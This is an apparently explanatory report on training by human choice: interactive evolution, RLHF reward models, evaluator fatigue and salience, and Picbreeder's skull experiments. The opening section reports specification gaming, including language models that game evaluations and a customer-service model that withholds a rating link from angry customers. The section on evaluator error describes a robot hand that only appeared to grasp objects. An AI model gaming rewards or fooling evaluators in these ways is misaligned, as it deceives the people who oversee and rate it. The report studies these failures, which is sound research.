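# When People Pick the Winners: Salience, Novelty and Fooled Evaluators in Systems Trained by Human Choice

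## Why people are asked to choose, and what their choices measure

Most machine learning systems improve by raising a score that a formula computes, but some rely on people's choices, votes or ratings instead. A person in this role, called an evaluator, might pick from a panel of images, compare two chatbot answers or rate a robot's movements. The system then produces more of what the evaluator favoured. Artists and engineers have bred pictures, melodies and product designs this way since the late 1980s. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that human comparisons could train deep neural networks on complicated tasks, and the companies that build chatbots later adopted the method.

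Designers ask people to choose largely because written objectives tend to go wrong. Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the stated objective or training signal without doing what its designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly hard, and the arm instead flipped it over, which put its bottom face on top and earned the reward. A fuller objective would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but such conditions are easy to leave out.

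The problem persists in more capable systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. The researchers tested leading language models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings, and every model gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor. In one setting, a customer service model was told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one. The customers were simulated, but the setting shows that the definition covers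 gaming a person's rating, which is also a training signal, as well as gaming a formula.

### Easier to judge than to specify

People are asked to choose because they can often recognise a good result that they could not produce themselves or write down as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task it calls "simple to judge but challenging to specify". An evaluator watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of terms for its height, the effort of its joints and its backward slide. It also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

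Most people can tell good lighting from bad in a computer-generated scene even if they have no idea how to position the lamps, according to *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers. In one experiment in the survey, people lit a computer-generated figure with three lamps, either by hand or by choosing among lightings that a program proposed. Choosing helped those with little or no experience. It gave experienced designers no significant advantage, since they knew what they wanted and could set it directly. The benefit of choosing therefore seems to depend on how much better people are at judging results than at producing them.

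Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward used to train language models in this way as at best a proxy for what people want. Lambert still considers it a core reason the method works that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A choice also shows only that someone preferred one answer to the others shown, and every one of those answers may have been wrong.

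### Breeding by selection

Interactive evolution is an evolutionary search in which a person, rather than a formula, picks which candidates reproduce. It goes back to a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which drew branching, insect-like figures called biomorphs. Dawkins chose a figure, the program mutated the genes that set the number and angles of its branches, and he chose again.

For a later version, described in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) first trained a neural network to turn a list of 20 numbers into a picture of a shoe, a face or a chair. The program draws 20 lists at random and shows the user the 20 pictures they produce. The user clicks on the ones with features worth keeping, and the lists behind them become the parents of the next panel. To make a child, the program takes two parents and tosses a coin for each of the 20 positions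 to decide which parent supplies the number. It then mutates about half of the lists by adding random noise, and the user controls the amount with a slider. Each panel also includes at least two entirely new pictures so that new features keep appearing. The user clicks again on the new panel and carries on until satisfied.

In a small test, 16 volunteers tried to recreate a particular shoe and a particular face over at least ten generations. The shoes generally came out close, but most people matched only a few characteristics of the face, and the process sometimes lost the best picture along the way. Each round gives the program very little information, because it records only whether a picture was picked or not, without why or by how much it was better.

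Users don't need to have a target. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) recommends human selection when what is good, meaningful or strange is too broad to encode, and notes that a person's criteria will probably change during the search. Changing criteria can be an advantage in exploration, though they would be a defect for an engineer with a fixed goal. On the website Picbreeder, for example, users bred recognisable images that later searches with a written target failed to reach.

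### Comparing pairs and training on the result

Interactive evolution needs a person at every step. This is impractical for reinforcement learning, where a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' judgments and score outputs in their place. In the experiments Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

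The three parts of their procedure run at the same time. The policy, which is the trained system's rule for choosing actions or words, acts in a simulated world and adjusts itself to earn more of the predicted reward. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sends each pair to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls the two equal or says they can't be compared. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. The program also refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy trains against the updated version.

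To get from choices to scores, the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a single number, its reward r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The chance that the evaluator prefers A is the exponential of A's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to about 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. When the model gives A an 88% chance, the penalty is about 0.13 if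 the person chose A and about 2.1 if the person chose B.

The resulting reward measures whatever explains the choices. If evaluators tend to pick longer answers, reward rises with length. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference, but this doesn't correct for errors that lean one way. They used comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also found that people had to keep giving judgments during training. When all the feedback was collected at the start, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

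The standard recipe for chatbots, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, adds a preliminary stage in which engineers train a language model on examples of questions with good answers. They then fit a reward model to human comparisons of its answers, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. RLHF is now one of several methods in this phase of training, along with rewards from programs that check whether answers are correct and judgments by other AI models. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not publicly known.

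The reward model may predict the evaluators' choices badly, in which case more comparisons can help. Or it may predict them well, but the evaluators favour the wrong outputs. More comparisons of the same kind will then only train the model to reproduce their error more accurately.

### Tired and inconsistent evaluators

People judge less carefully and consistently as they evaluate more candidates, a decline called user fatigue. Takagi calls it the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution and puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. With panels of 20, that is at most 400 candidates, far fewer than automated searches typically evaluate. Screen size also limits how many pictures a person can compare at once. Sounds and films are harder to compare because the evaluator has to remember earlier candidates.

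Some remedies reduce the evaluator's work. People can't reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a scale of 100, and tests in Takagi's survey found that using five or seven levels tired them significantly less. Simulations suggested that the loss of precision would begin to matter only after several tens or hundreds of generations, more than any person would complete. Other researchers had a program predict the user's ratings for 200 candidates and display only the ten most promising, a modest forerunner of the reward model. Such predictions are difficult because people rate candidates relative to the others on display, so a "good" from the second generation may not mean the same as one from the tenth.

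How much judgment deteriorates over a long job is harder to establish. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label in increasingly long runs, as one would expect of people who had stopped paying attention. Speed did not explain the decline. The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, so the effects of tiredness and scheduling are hard to separate. Labelling tweets is also a different task from choosing between outputs.

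*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test. Ten people repeated their own comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. Leaving ties aside, someone with a settled preference who chooses against it one time in five would be expected to match their earlier choices at the same rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but agreement was low enough on pairs marked only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

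Inconsistent judgments can still be useful, because random errors cancel out over many of them. Takagi reports simulations in which evolutionary search worked well despite realistic fluctuations in human ratings. But averaging preserves a bias that many evaluators share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show mathematically in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They argue that stressful working conditions could create such a bias, though they offer this as a hypothesis, without measurements.

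Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and question whether people always have a preference to measure. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on whatever feature stands out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency alone would be unlikely to shift the average that far, though the filter may have removed people with different views as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one answer is clearly better, many choices probably do reflect stable preferences.

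### Four ways choice and worth can part

Even a rested and consistent evaluator can make choices that don't match what the designer wanted, for at least four reasons.

An output may win because of its salience, which is its power to draw attention, whatever its worth. In the experiments in *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice* (2012), people chose between two food items, one of which the researchers had made brighter. Brightness helped to predict the choice, and did so more strongly when people saw the items only briefly. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of related work, reports that people were 6% to 11% more likely to choose an item they had seen for 900 milliseconds than one they had seen for 300. Novelty bias, a tendency to choose an option because it is new or unlike the others, can work in a similar way, for example when one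 picture differs from a panel of near-copies.

Experiments can easily confuse noticing an option with liking it. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* separated an option's value from the goal of the task, and found that attention strengthens whichever evidence matters for the task rather than adding value. Earlier studies had always asked people to pick what they preferred, so value and goal coincided, and longer looks at the chosen option could suggest that looking made it more attractive. On this account, the wording of an evaluator's instructions partly determines what a striking output gains from being looked at.

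Liking causes trouble when an evaluator examines the candidates properly and sincerely prefers one for a quality the designer did not want to reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers, which look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. Whether liking counts as an error depends on the purpose. A picture for the user's wall is meant mostly to be liked, but people can like medical advice that is wrong.

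Sometimes evaluators miss a fault because they see only part of what the system did, a condition called partial observability. In the best-known case, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, and so only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators may judge the visible part correctly, but selection then does not correct faults in the hidden part, or it favours concealment if hiding a fault is easier than avoiding it.

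Finally, an output may persuade. The evaluator sees the whole answer, and the answer itself leads them to a false conclusion, as when a fluent but incorrect explanation beats a clumsy correct one. Showing that this has happened requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome, established independently of the evaluator. The evaluator's confidence can't be used as evidence because persuasion changes it.

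Several of these effects can operate on the same output, but each requires different evidence. For example, a study that varies viewing time may reveal an effect of salience but provides little evidence about a fault that no camera recorded.

### Fifteen candidates

How much damage can salience do? The following calculation is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers rather than measurements. An evaluator looks at fifteen candidates. Each has a value v, which is what the designer cares about, and a salience a. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator picks the candidate with the highest

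v + w·a + noise,

where w is the weight that salience carries and the noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, stands for inattention and error.

The largest of 15 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.74, so an evaluator who responded to value alone, without noise, would obtain a winner with an average value of 1.74. In the noisy case one multiplies 1.74 by the correlation between a candidate's value and its total score. If ρ is the correlation between value and salience, the winner's average value is

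1.74 × (1 + wρ) / √(2 + w² + 2wρ).

| Weight on salience (w) | Correlation of value and salience (ρ) | Winner's average value | Winner's average salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

As long as value and salience are independent, the evaluator's preference for striking candidates weakens selection for value but never reverses it. At w = 2, the winner is on average twice as far above the mean in salience as in value, but its value is still higher than the average of 0 for a candidate picked at random. Even at an unrealistically high weight of 10, the winner's value averages about 0.17.

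In the bottom row, striking candidates tend to be worse, and the evaluator gives salience twice the weight of value. The winner is then worse on average than a random pick. This happens when w times ρ falls below −1, which at w = 2 requires a correlation below −0.5. If the trade-off or the preference for striking candidates is mild, selection still favors value, but less strongly. Once selection turns against value, adding candidates lowers the winner's average value further, from −0.18 with 15 candidates to −0.26 with 100.

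## Picbreeder: images that people found and a written target could not

Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened in August 2007, let visitors breed pictures by choosing from panels of fifteen. It is probably the strongest evidence that people can find, by choosing, things that a search with a written target misses. Its users bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Two researchers later set that skull as the target for the same software and allowed far more candidates and generations, but all 20 attempts failed.

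### How users bred the pictures

A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network draws each picture. The program gives the network the position of each point and its distance from the centre, and the network returns a colour for that point. Its units compute simple functions. A sine wave produces repetition, and a bell-shaped curve produces symmetry because it has the same value on both sides of its centre. Such functions make orderly patterns much more likely than colouring points at random would, but they don't produce skulls by themselves. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) bred networks by selecting at random, and the results had structure but resembled nothing familiar.

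A user who started from scratch saw pictures made by simple networks, each with one hidden unit and five connections. The user picked between one and fourteen of the fifteen pictures as parents. The program then made the next panel using an algorithm called NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT). It altered some of the parents' connection weights at random and occasionally added a unit or a connection, so the networks could grow more complex over the generations. Users could go back to an earlier panel, ask for a new one from the same parents, or save their work and continue another day.

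A single user would normally tire long before reaching most of the pictures Picbreeder became known for, so the site let users branch, or start from a picture someone else had published. The original stayed on the site for others to develop in different directions. On average, a published picture had gone through about 20 generations under its last user and 151 in total, counting its ancestors. By August 2010, the site had over 7,500 published pictures, and 88% of them were branches.

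Branching also meant that users didn't have to agree. The Living Image Project, a website that ran from 2006 to 2007, bred pictures from the same kind of network but asked all its visitors to vote on one shared panel. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed 25 generations. Secretan and colleagues argue that it could hardly move towards anything recognisable because the voters couldn't coordinate their conflicting choices. Both sites relied on human choice, so how Picbreeder combined its users' choices probably mattered as much as having people choose.

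More breeding did not reliably make pictures more popular. The correlation between a picture's total number of generations and its average user rating was only 0.09. Most top-rated pictures also came from parents that were not top-rated, so a site that kept only its most popular pictures would have lost the ancestors of many later favourites.

### The skull as a target

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six greyscale pictures from Picbreeder and made each the target of an automated search. They used Picbreeder's software and kept its settings where possible, but replaced the user with a formula. They enlarged each generation from 15 candidates to 150 and let the search run for 30,000 generations, so one run could examine 4.5 million candidates. The users who bred the Skull, as the researchers call it, reached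 it after 74 panels, or 1,110 pictures.

The formula compares a candidate with the target on a grid of 128 by 128 points. It uses the brightness of each point and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If one of these features has the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference between them is

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

This is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the values move apart. A gap of 0.1 already gives a difference of 0.39, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.92. The program averages d over all the features and computes the candidate's score, or fitness:

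fitness = 1 − (average d)².

A perfect copy scores 1. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if it scored above 0.75, which requires an average d below 0.5. They checked by eye that pictures above this threshold were reasonable likenesses. They also tested whether the formula could guide a search. For the easiest target, they supplied the correct network structure, so the search had to find only the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

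In the main experiment the search had to find the structure as well. The averages below cover successful runs only.

| Target | Successful runs, of 20 | Average generations, automated | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections, automated | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
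| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The runs aimed at the Skull never reached the threshold. This was a failure to satisfy the objective rather than specification gaming, in which a bad skull would have scored well. Woolley and Stanley show the best results of ten of these runs, and the networks have between 22 and 29 connections, about half as many as the users' network.

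The runs that succeeded come closer to gaming. They reproduced the simpler pictures, but with networks much larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley explain that the formula rewards any small change that brings part of the picture closer to the target, so the search adds a bit of network to fix one part, then another bit to fix the next. A regularity such as symmetry, which a single unit could supply, can end up as separate pieces that happen to line up. Woolley's 2012 dissertation, *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, describes such solutions as brittle and as "exploiting idiosyncratic features in the target". Each piece fits that one picture and might fit nothing else. The experiment measured the networks' size but not how they responded to changes, so their brittleness is an inference.

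Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whether the designer wanted only a picture of a crescent or a network from which to breed further pictures. The designer got the picture, but the network that produced it was clumsier than the one users had found, and the score did not reflect the difference.

### Stepping stones

Woolley and Stanley say the searches failed because reaching a target requires stepping stones, intermediate pictures that often look nothing like it. The Skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The crescent, from generation 12, was also used as a target. Users who were not looking for a skull selected these pictures for their own appeal, but a formula that rewards resemblance to a skull would tend to discard them.

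The Eye allows a direct comparison because one automated run did reach it. The user who first bred it took 12 generations, and for about the first seven the pictures looked nothing like an eye. The automated run took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate pictures did look like an eye.

This explanation doesn't require people to be good at spotting which pictures will lead to something interesting. People with a fixed target seem to do badly too. Users who came to Picbreeder to breed something in particular often found it frustrating, and Woolley and Stanley consider it virtually impossible even for a person to breed the Skull again from scratch. They base this on practical experience, without a controlled test, but Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers also had trouble recreating a given face. Picbreeder's advantage seems to have come from having no fixed target, and letting many people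 follow their own interests is one way to achieve that.

Not all of the results fit equally well. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, point out that a face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth appeared in the Skull's ancestry before the skull itself, so the last steps did resemble the goal. The Warp is harder to explain. Users reached it in five generations, with a smaller network than the Eye's, yet every automated run aimed at it failed. Five generations are too few for a long chain of misleading ancestors to be the reason, but the scoring formula may have suited that picture badly.

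### Objections and replies

Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull as a target after users had already found it. Picbreeder users didn't need to breed that particular picture, since any other interesting one would have done as well, but the automated search had to reproduce it exactly. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the automated search.

Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder produced the Skull only once and has shown no tendency to produce it again. They reply that the real result is the steady supply of recognisable pictures, including cars, dolphins, butterflies, planets and a penguin. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The contrast between 74 generations and 30,000 suggests that people find the Skull faster, whereas in their reply Woolley and Stanley claim only that people without a target find many interesting things.

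Despite this objection, a difference in effort alone does not explain the result. Secretan and colleagues count over 140,000 generations behind the published pictures, which at 15 pictures each comes to about 2.1 million. Even if all of these are counted toward the Skull, a single run of the automated search that failed examined more than twice as many.

The published collection leaves out every series that a user abandoned, so it shows what people can find by this method but not how often they find nothing. Woolley and Stanley say that novices who don't aim at anything in particular frequently find appealing pictures within 10 to 30 generations, often after branching from someone else's work, but they give no success rate. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, published more than half of the top-rated pictures, while most visitors only looked around.

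The scoring formula might also be to blame, since it compares pictures crudely, by matching brightness point by point. Woolley and Stanley reply that a better measure of resemblance would make the search less likely to succeed, because it would penalise the crescent and the dish even more for not being skulls. Their argument counts against more accurate measures of resemblance, but it does not rule out that a different kind of search could succeed with the same target.

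Later work suggests that a written target could also find these images. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, tried again to recreate pictures that users had bred. Their method keeps a large collection of good but different candidates and protects each in its own niche, so a promising but unusual candidate can survive even when others score higher. Without a person choosing the parents, it far outperformed a search that pursued only the best score. Much of what people contributed on Picbreeder may therefore have been variety, which a program can also maintain.

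### The same skull, built differently

Kumar and colleagues also reproduced the Skull from its own pixels. They used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. First they rearranged the users' network into regular layers without changing what it computed. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to give the right colour at every point. The resulting picture looks identical to the original. Gradient descent failed on the network's original, irregular layout, but the success shows that a written target can produce the Skull. The 2011 failure involved one combination of target and search method.

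The two networks differ internally. Each unit responds to every point in the picture, so its responses can be drawn as a picture too, which let the researchers compare the networks unit by unit. In the network from Picbreeder, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the final layer. The researchers call the first arrangement a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation.

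The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Changing weights in the trained network smears or distorts the skull in ways that correspond to nothing in particular. The researchers chose which examples to print, but they also released the full set. They found similar differences for two other Picbreeder images.

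This adds evidence for the suspicion from 2011 that a perfect score can conceal a poor solution. It also raises the question of why users' choices favoured well-organised networks, when users were picking pictures and not networks. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) suggest in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* that a network in which random changes produce coherent variations gives its user a better panel to choose from next time, and that users are more likely to publish what they breed from it. Across the site, pictures with better-organised networks tended to have more published descendants. The measure is noisy, since a picture on the front page attracts more breeders whatever its network looks like.

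The comparison with gradient descent can't show how much of the difference is due to human choice. The Picbreeder network grew from a simple one and passed through many earlier pictures, while the trained network had its full size from the start and only one picture to learn. Kumar and colleagues think it mattered that symmetry was discovered first, then a face, then the skull. They acknowledge that the role of NEAT is unclear, but note that NEAT also produced bloated networks in 2011 when it had a target. The 2011 comparison keeps the algorithm the same, but it rests on the three simplest pictures. They also hypothesize that large language models contain the same kind of disorder.

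Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference matters in practice. They trained both kinds of network to change a picture, for instance by opening the skull's mouth, and then to change it back, using only part of the picture as training data. After 30 such cycles, the Picbreeder networks still drew the rest of the picture well, while the conventionally trained ones had visibly corrupted it. The advantage held for four changes to three pictures but disappeared when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull.

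The four changes came from variations that the Picbreeder networks could already produce by altering a single weight, which might have given those networks an advantage. So Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model draw a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The Picbreeder network again forgot less, although not all the other edits they tried worked equally well. They also passed on part of the benefit without any human choice, by training a new network to imitate the Picbreeder network's internal organisation.

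### A picture with nothing to get wrong

Picbreeder's users only had to choose pictures that interested them, so they could hardly be mistaken about whether they had succeeded. If a picture looked like a skull to them, no later measurement could show that it was a failure. Some users may have picked a picture only because it stood out from fourteen duller ones, and no one can tell from the site's records whether they liked it. This hardly matters in an open-ended search, but it would matter a great deal if the evaluator had to judge whether a robot had grasped an object or whether an answer was correct.

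A finished picture concealed only the quality of its network. Kumar and colleagues call the skull from gradient descent an "imposter", and a person shown it beside the original could not tell which was which. Picbreeder's users could favour the better networks without seeing them because the difference showed up in the next panel of offspring. They never faced a fault that stayed hidden, or a picture that only appeared to meet a goal, so we cannot infer from their success whether people would notice one.

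## What catches the eye of people breeding shapes, pictures and music

Picbreeder recorded which pictures people clicked on but not why. In *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking*, Cheney, Clune and colleagues (2013) bred objects using people's attention instead of their clicks. The screen showed fifteen coloured shapes in three rows of five, each turning on its vertical axis, and an eye tracker below it recorded where the person was looking. The shapes were generated by the same kind of network as Picbreeder's images, extended to three dimensions.

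### Attention as the fitness score

Several times a second, the program works out which shape the person is looking at and adds the elapsed time to that shape's total. The generation ends when one total reaches 1,000 milliseconds. Each shape's fitness is its total, with a minimum of 1, and the program uses these scores to breed the next fifteen. If the person's gaze settles on one shape straight away, the generation lasts one second and the other fourteen, which the person never looked at, each score 1.

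Cheney and colleagues hoped this would tire people less than clicking. It also gives more information than a click, because every shape gets a graded score.

Cheney and colleagues also welcomed the fact that people can't fully control where they look. In an experiment they cite, items with a unique orientation drew people's attention involuntarily. Other research had found that a search can do better by rewarding novelty than by rewarding progress towards a goal. Cheney's team reasoned from these two findings that if unusual shapes attract the eye, selection by eye tracking will favour novelty without anyone having to ask for it. Salience was thus part of their design, though it would be a source of error in most systems in this field.

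The two findings don't match exactly. Novelty search, the method behind the second finding, compares each candidate with a record of what the search has already found. Whether a shape on a screen stands out depends only on its fourteen neighbours, so it can stand out even if the person saw many like it ten generations earlier.

The results were preliminary. The researchers gave people a target with one of two sizes, three colours and three forms, and told them to pay attention to the shapes that most resembled it. One person reached a small blue oval after 39 generations, and another trial produced a small red cone after 3. In most trials people felt that they had succeeded. There were only 18 possible targets, and three panels hold 45 shapes, so luck may explain much of the faster result. In a free session without a target, one person bred shapes resembling a computer monitor. The researchers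 had designed a comparison with mouse clicks but had not completed it, so the paper doesn't establish that gaze works as well as clicking.

### What a long look means

A person may look at a shape for a long time because it is attractive, odd, ugly or hard to make out. Cheney and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a headset that reads brain signals, hoping to add people's emotional reactions to the gaze data. The signals were so noisy that the researchers couldn't tell even strong liking from strong dislike.

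One argument for using viewing time is that people look longer at what they later choose. In a study of Yellow Pages advertisements, people spent 54% more time on the ads of businesses they ended up choosing, and another study found a similar pattern for brands. But breeding from gaze relies on the reverse inference, that people prefer what they look at longer. In a panel of fifteen options, a 54% advantage would give the eventual favourite about 10% of the viewing time and each of the others about 6.4%. Over five seconds, the difference is less than a fifth of a second, and one puzzled glance at an ugly shape could cancel it. The people in these studies were also trying to choose something, so the task may have influenced where they looked.

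In *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*, Makin, Bertamini and colleagues (2016) bred patterns of twelve grey dots. One gene set how far the dots strayed from perfect mirror symmetry. People saw four patterns at a time for about five seconds, and the program scored each pattern mainly by how long they looked at it, but also by whether they looked at it first or returned to it. The researchers gave three groups of 18 people different instructions and ran the program another 18 times with nobody watching.

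The patterns became much more symmetrical over 20 generations when people looked for symmetry. Symmetry increased less when people looked for patterns they liked, but it still increased for 17 of the 18 people in this group. The third group only had to watch the screen closely, and their patterns changed no more than those in the runs without a viewer. About six of these people bred more symmetrical patterns, and about as many bred more irregular ones.

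Gaze therefore selected consistently only when people had a question to answer. Cheney and colleagues' participants had one too, so the blue oval may show that people can deliberately select with their eyes, as they would with a mouse. It is weak evidence that involuntary attention drove the selection.

Makin and colleagues' patterns were a weak test of salience, however, because all were plain grey dots. The researchers think more striking patterns might have produced different results in the group without a task. They also warn that a high score means only that a pattern attracted the eye, and an unpleasant pattern may do that too. An earlier proposal, *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user's fatigue in IEC* (2008), assumed that the longer a person examines a candidate, the better it is.

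Viewing time also affects what can win. In *Investigating preferences for color-shape combinations with gaze driven optimization method*, people had 1.5 seconds to find the most pleasing of eight coloured shapes. That is less than a fifth of a second per shape, so a shape that didn't attract the eye quickly had little chance of scoring, however pleasing it was.

### Formulas that matched people's choices

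Ekárt, Joó and colleagues at Aston University studied what guides people's choices by recording clicks, which are easier to interpret than glances. For *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* (2012), they set up a website where 137 people took part in 498 sessions. Users picked the best two of sixteen images in each of at least 25 generations. The images were in greyscale because people in earlier tests had wavered between images whose colours they liked and others whose shapes they liked.

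The program scored every image with four measures of beauty from earlier research. One checks whether the contrasts between neighbouring points follow a bell curve, as they do in many paintings. Two others favour complex images that come from a simple formula. The last compares the variety of brightness in each quarter of the image with that in the whole.

For each user, the program then found the pair of measures that best fitted their choices. It counted a choice as consistent with a pair unless one of the user's previous picks scored at least as well on both measures and better on one. Users followed their best pair more than 79% of the time, which Ekárt and colleagues consider a consistent pattern. But random clicking would often pass this test too. If the two measures are independent, a random image will pass against two earlier random images 61% of the time (11 cases in 18). The program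 also kept the best of six pairs, which raises that figure further.

The next stage showed that the measures had captured little of what users liked. The program bred 16 generations using the user's best pair of measures in place of the user's choices, then asked the user to rate the winning image. Very few people were really satisfied. Many of the winners were mostly random noise, which was one of the program's building blocks. Noise scored highest of all the building blocks on three of the four measures and fourth on the other. It appeared in only 40 of the images that users had bred, but 320 times in the ones the program bred alone.

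This is specification gaming of a formula that seemed to match people's choices. The test compared each pick only with the user's earlier picks and ignored the images the user passed over. Someone could reject noise every time and still appear to follow measures that rate noise highly. A reward model trained on comparisons also learns from the rejected output, so it could learn to score noise low if noise was among the options.

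Ekárt and colleagues removed the noise and ran 24 more sessions. This time eight people liked the automatic image, ten were neutral and six disliked it.

### Offering people something strange

If people have a strong taste for the unusual, they should choose an unusual picture when offered one. Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011), in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, came close to testing this. Their program, EvoEco, makes pictures by sending small agents across a grid, colouring each point they visit. In each generation, users chose one picture from a panel of sixteen, and most of the next panel descended from it. One place on the panel went to a picture from a special search, and the researchers assigned each user one of three kinds of search.

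The random search added a new random picture. The distance search bred 160 candidates and kept the one that differed most from a memory of about 12,000 pictures, as measured by three statistics of colour and brightness. The creativity search looked for a picture whose offspring would fall in a range of those statistics not yet covered by the memory.

Users rarely chose the special picture from the distance or creativity search, and picked the random ones more often. This is evidence against the idea that users are simply drawn to whatever is most different. However, the unusual pictures may also have been ugly, and the creativity search had selected its pictures for their offspring rather than their own appearance.

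After finishing, 96 people rated the pictures that the program had suggested, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the average ratings.

| Suggested pictures | Random search | Creativity search | Distance search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing | 2.73 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Creative | 2.77 | 2.23 | 3.13 |
| Novel | 2.72 | 2.42 | 3.43 |

The search for the greatest difference produced the pictures people found least novel. Kowaliw and colleagues suggest that this search kept pushing the population away from the direction the user had chosen. The result also shows that a program's measure of difference does not always match what people see as different.

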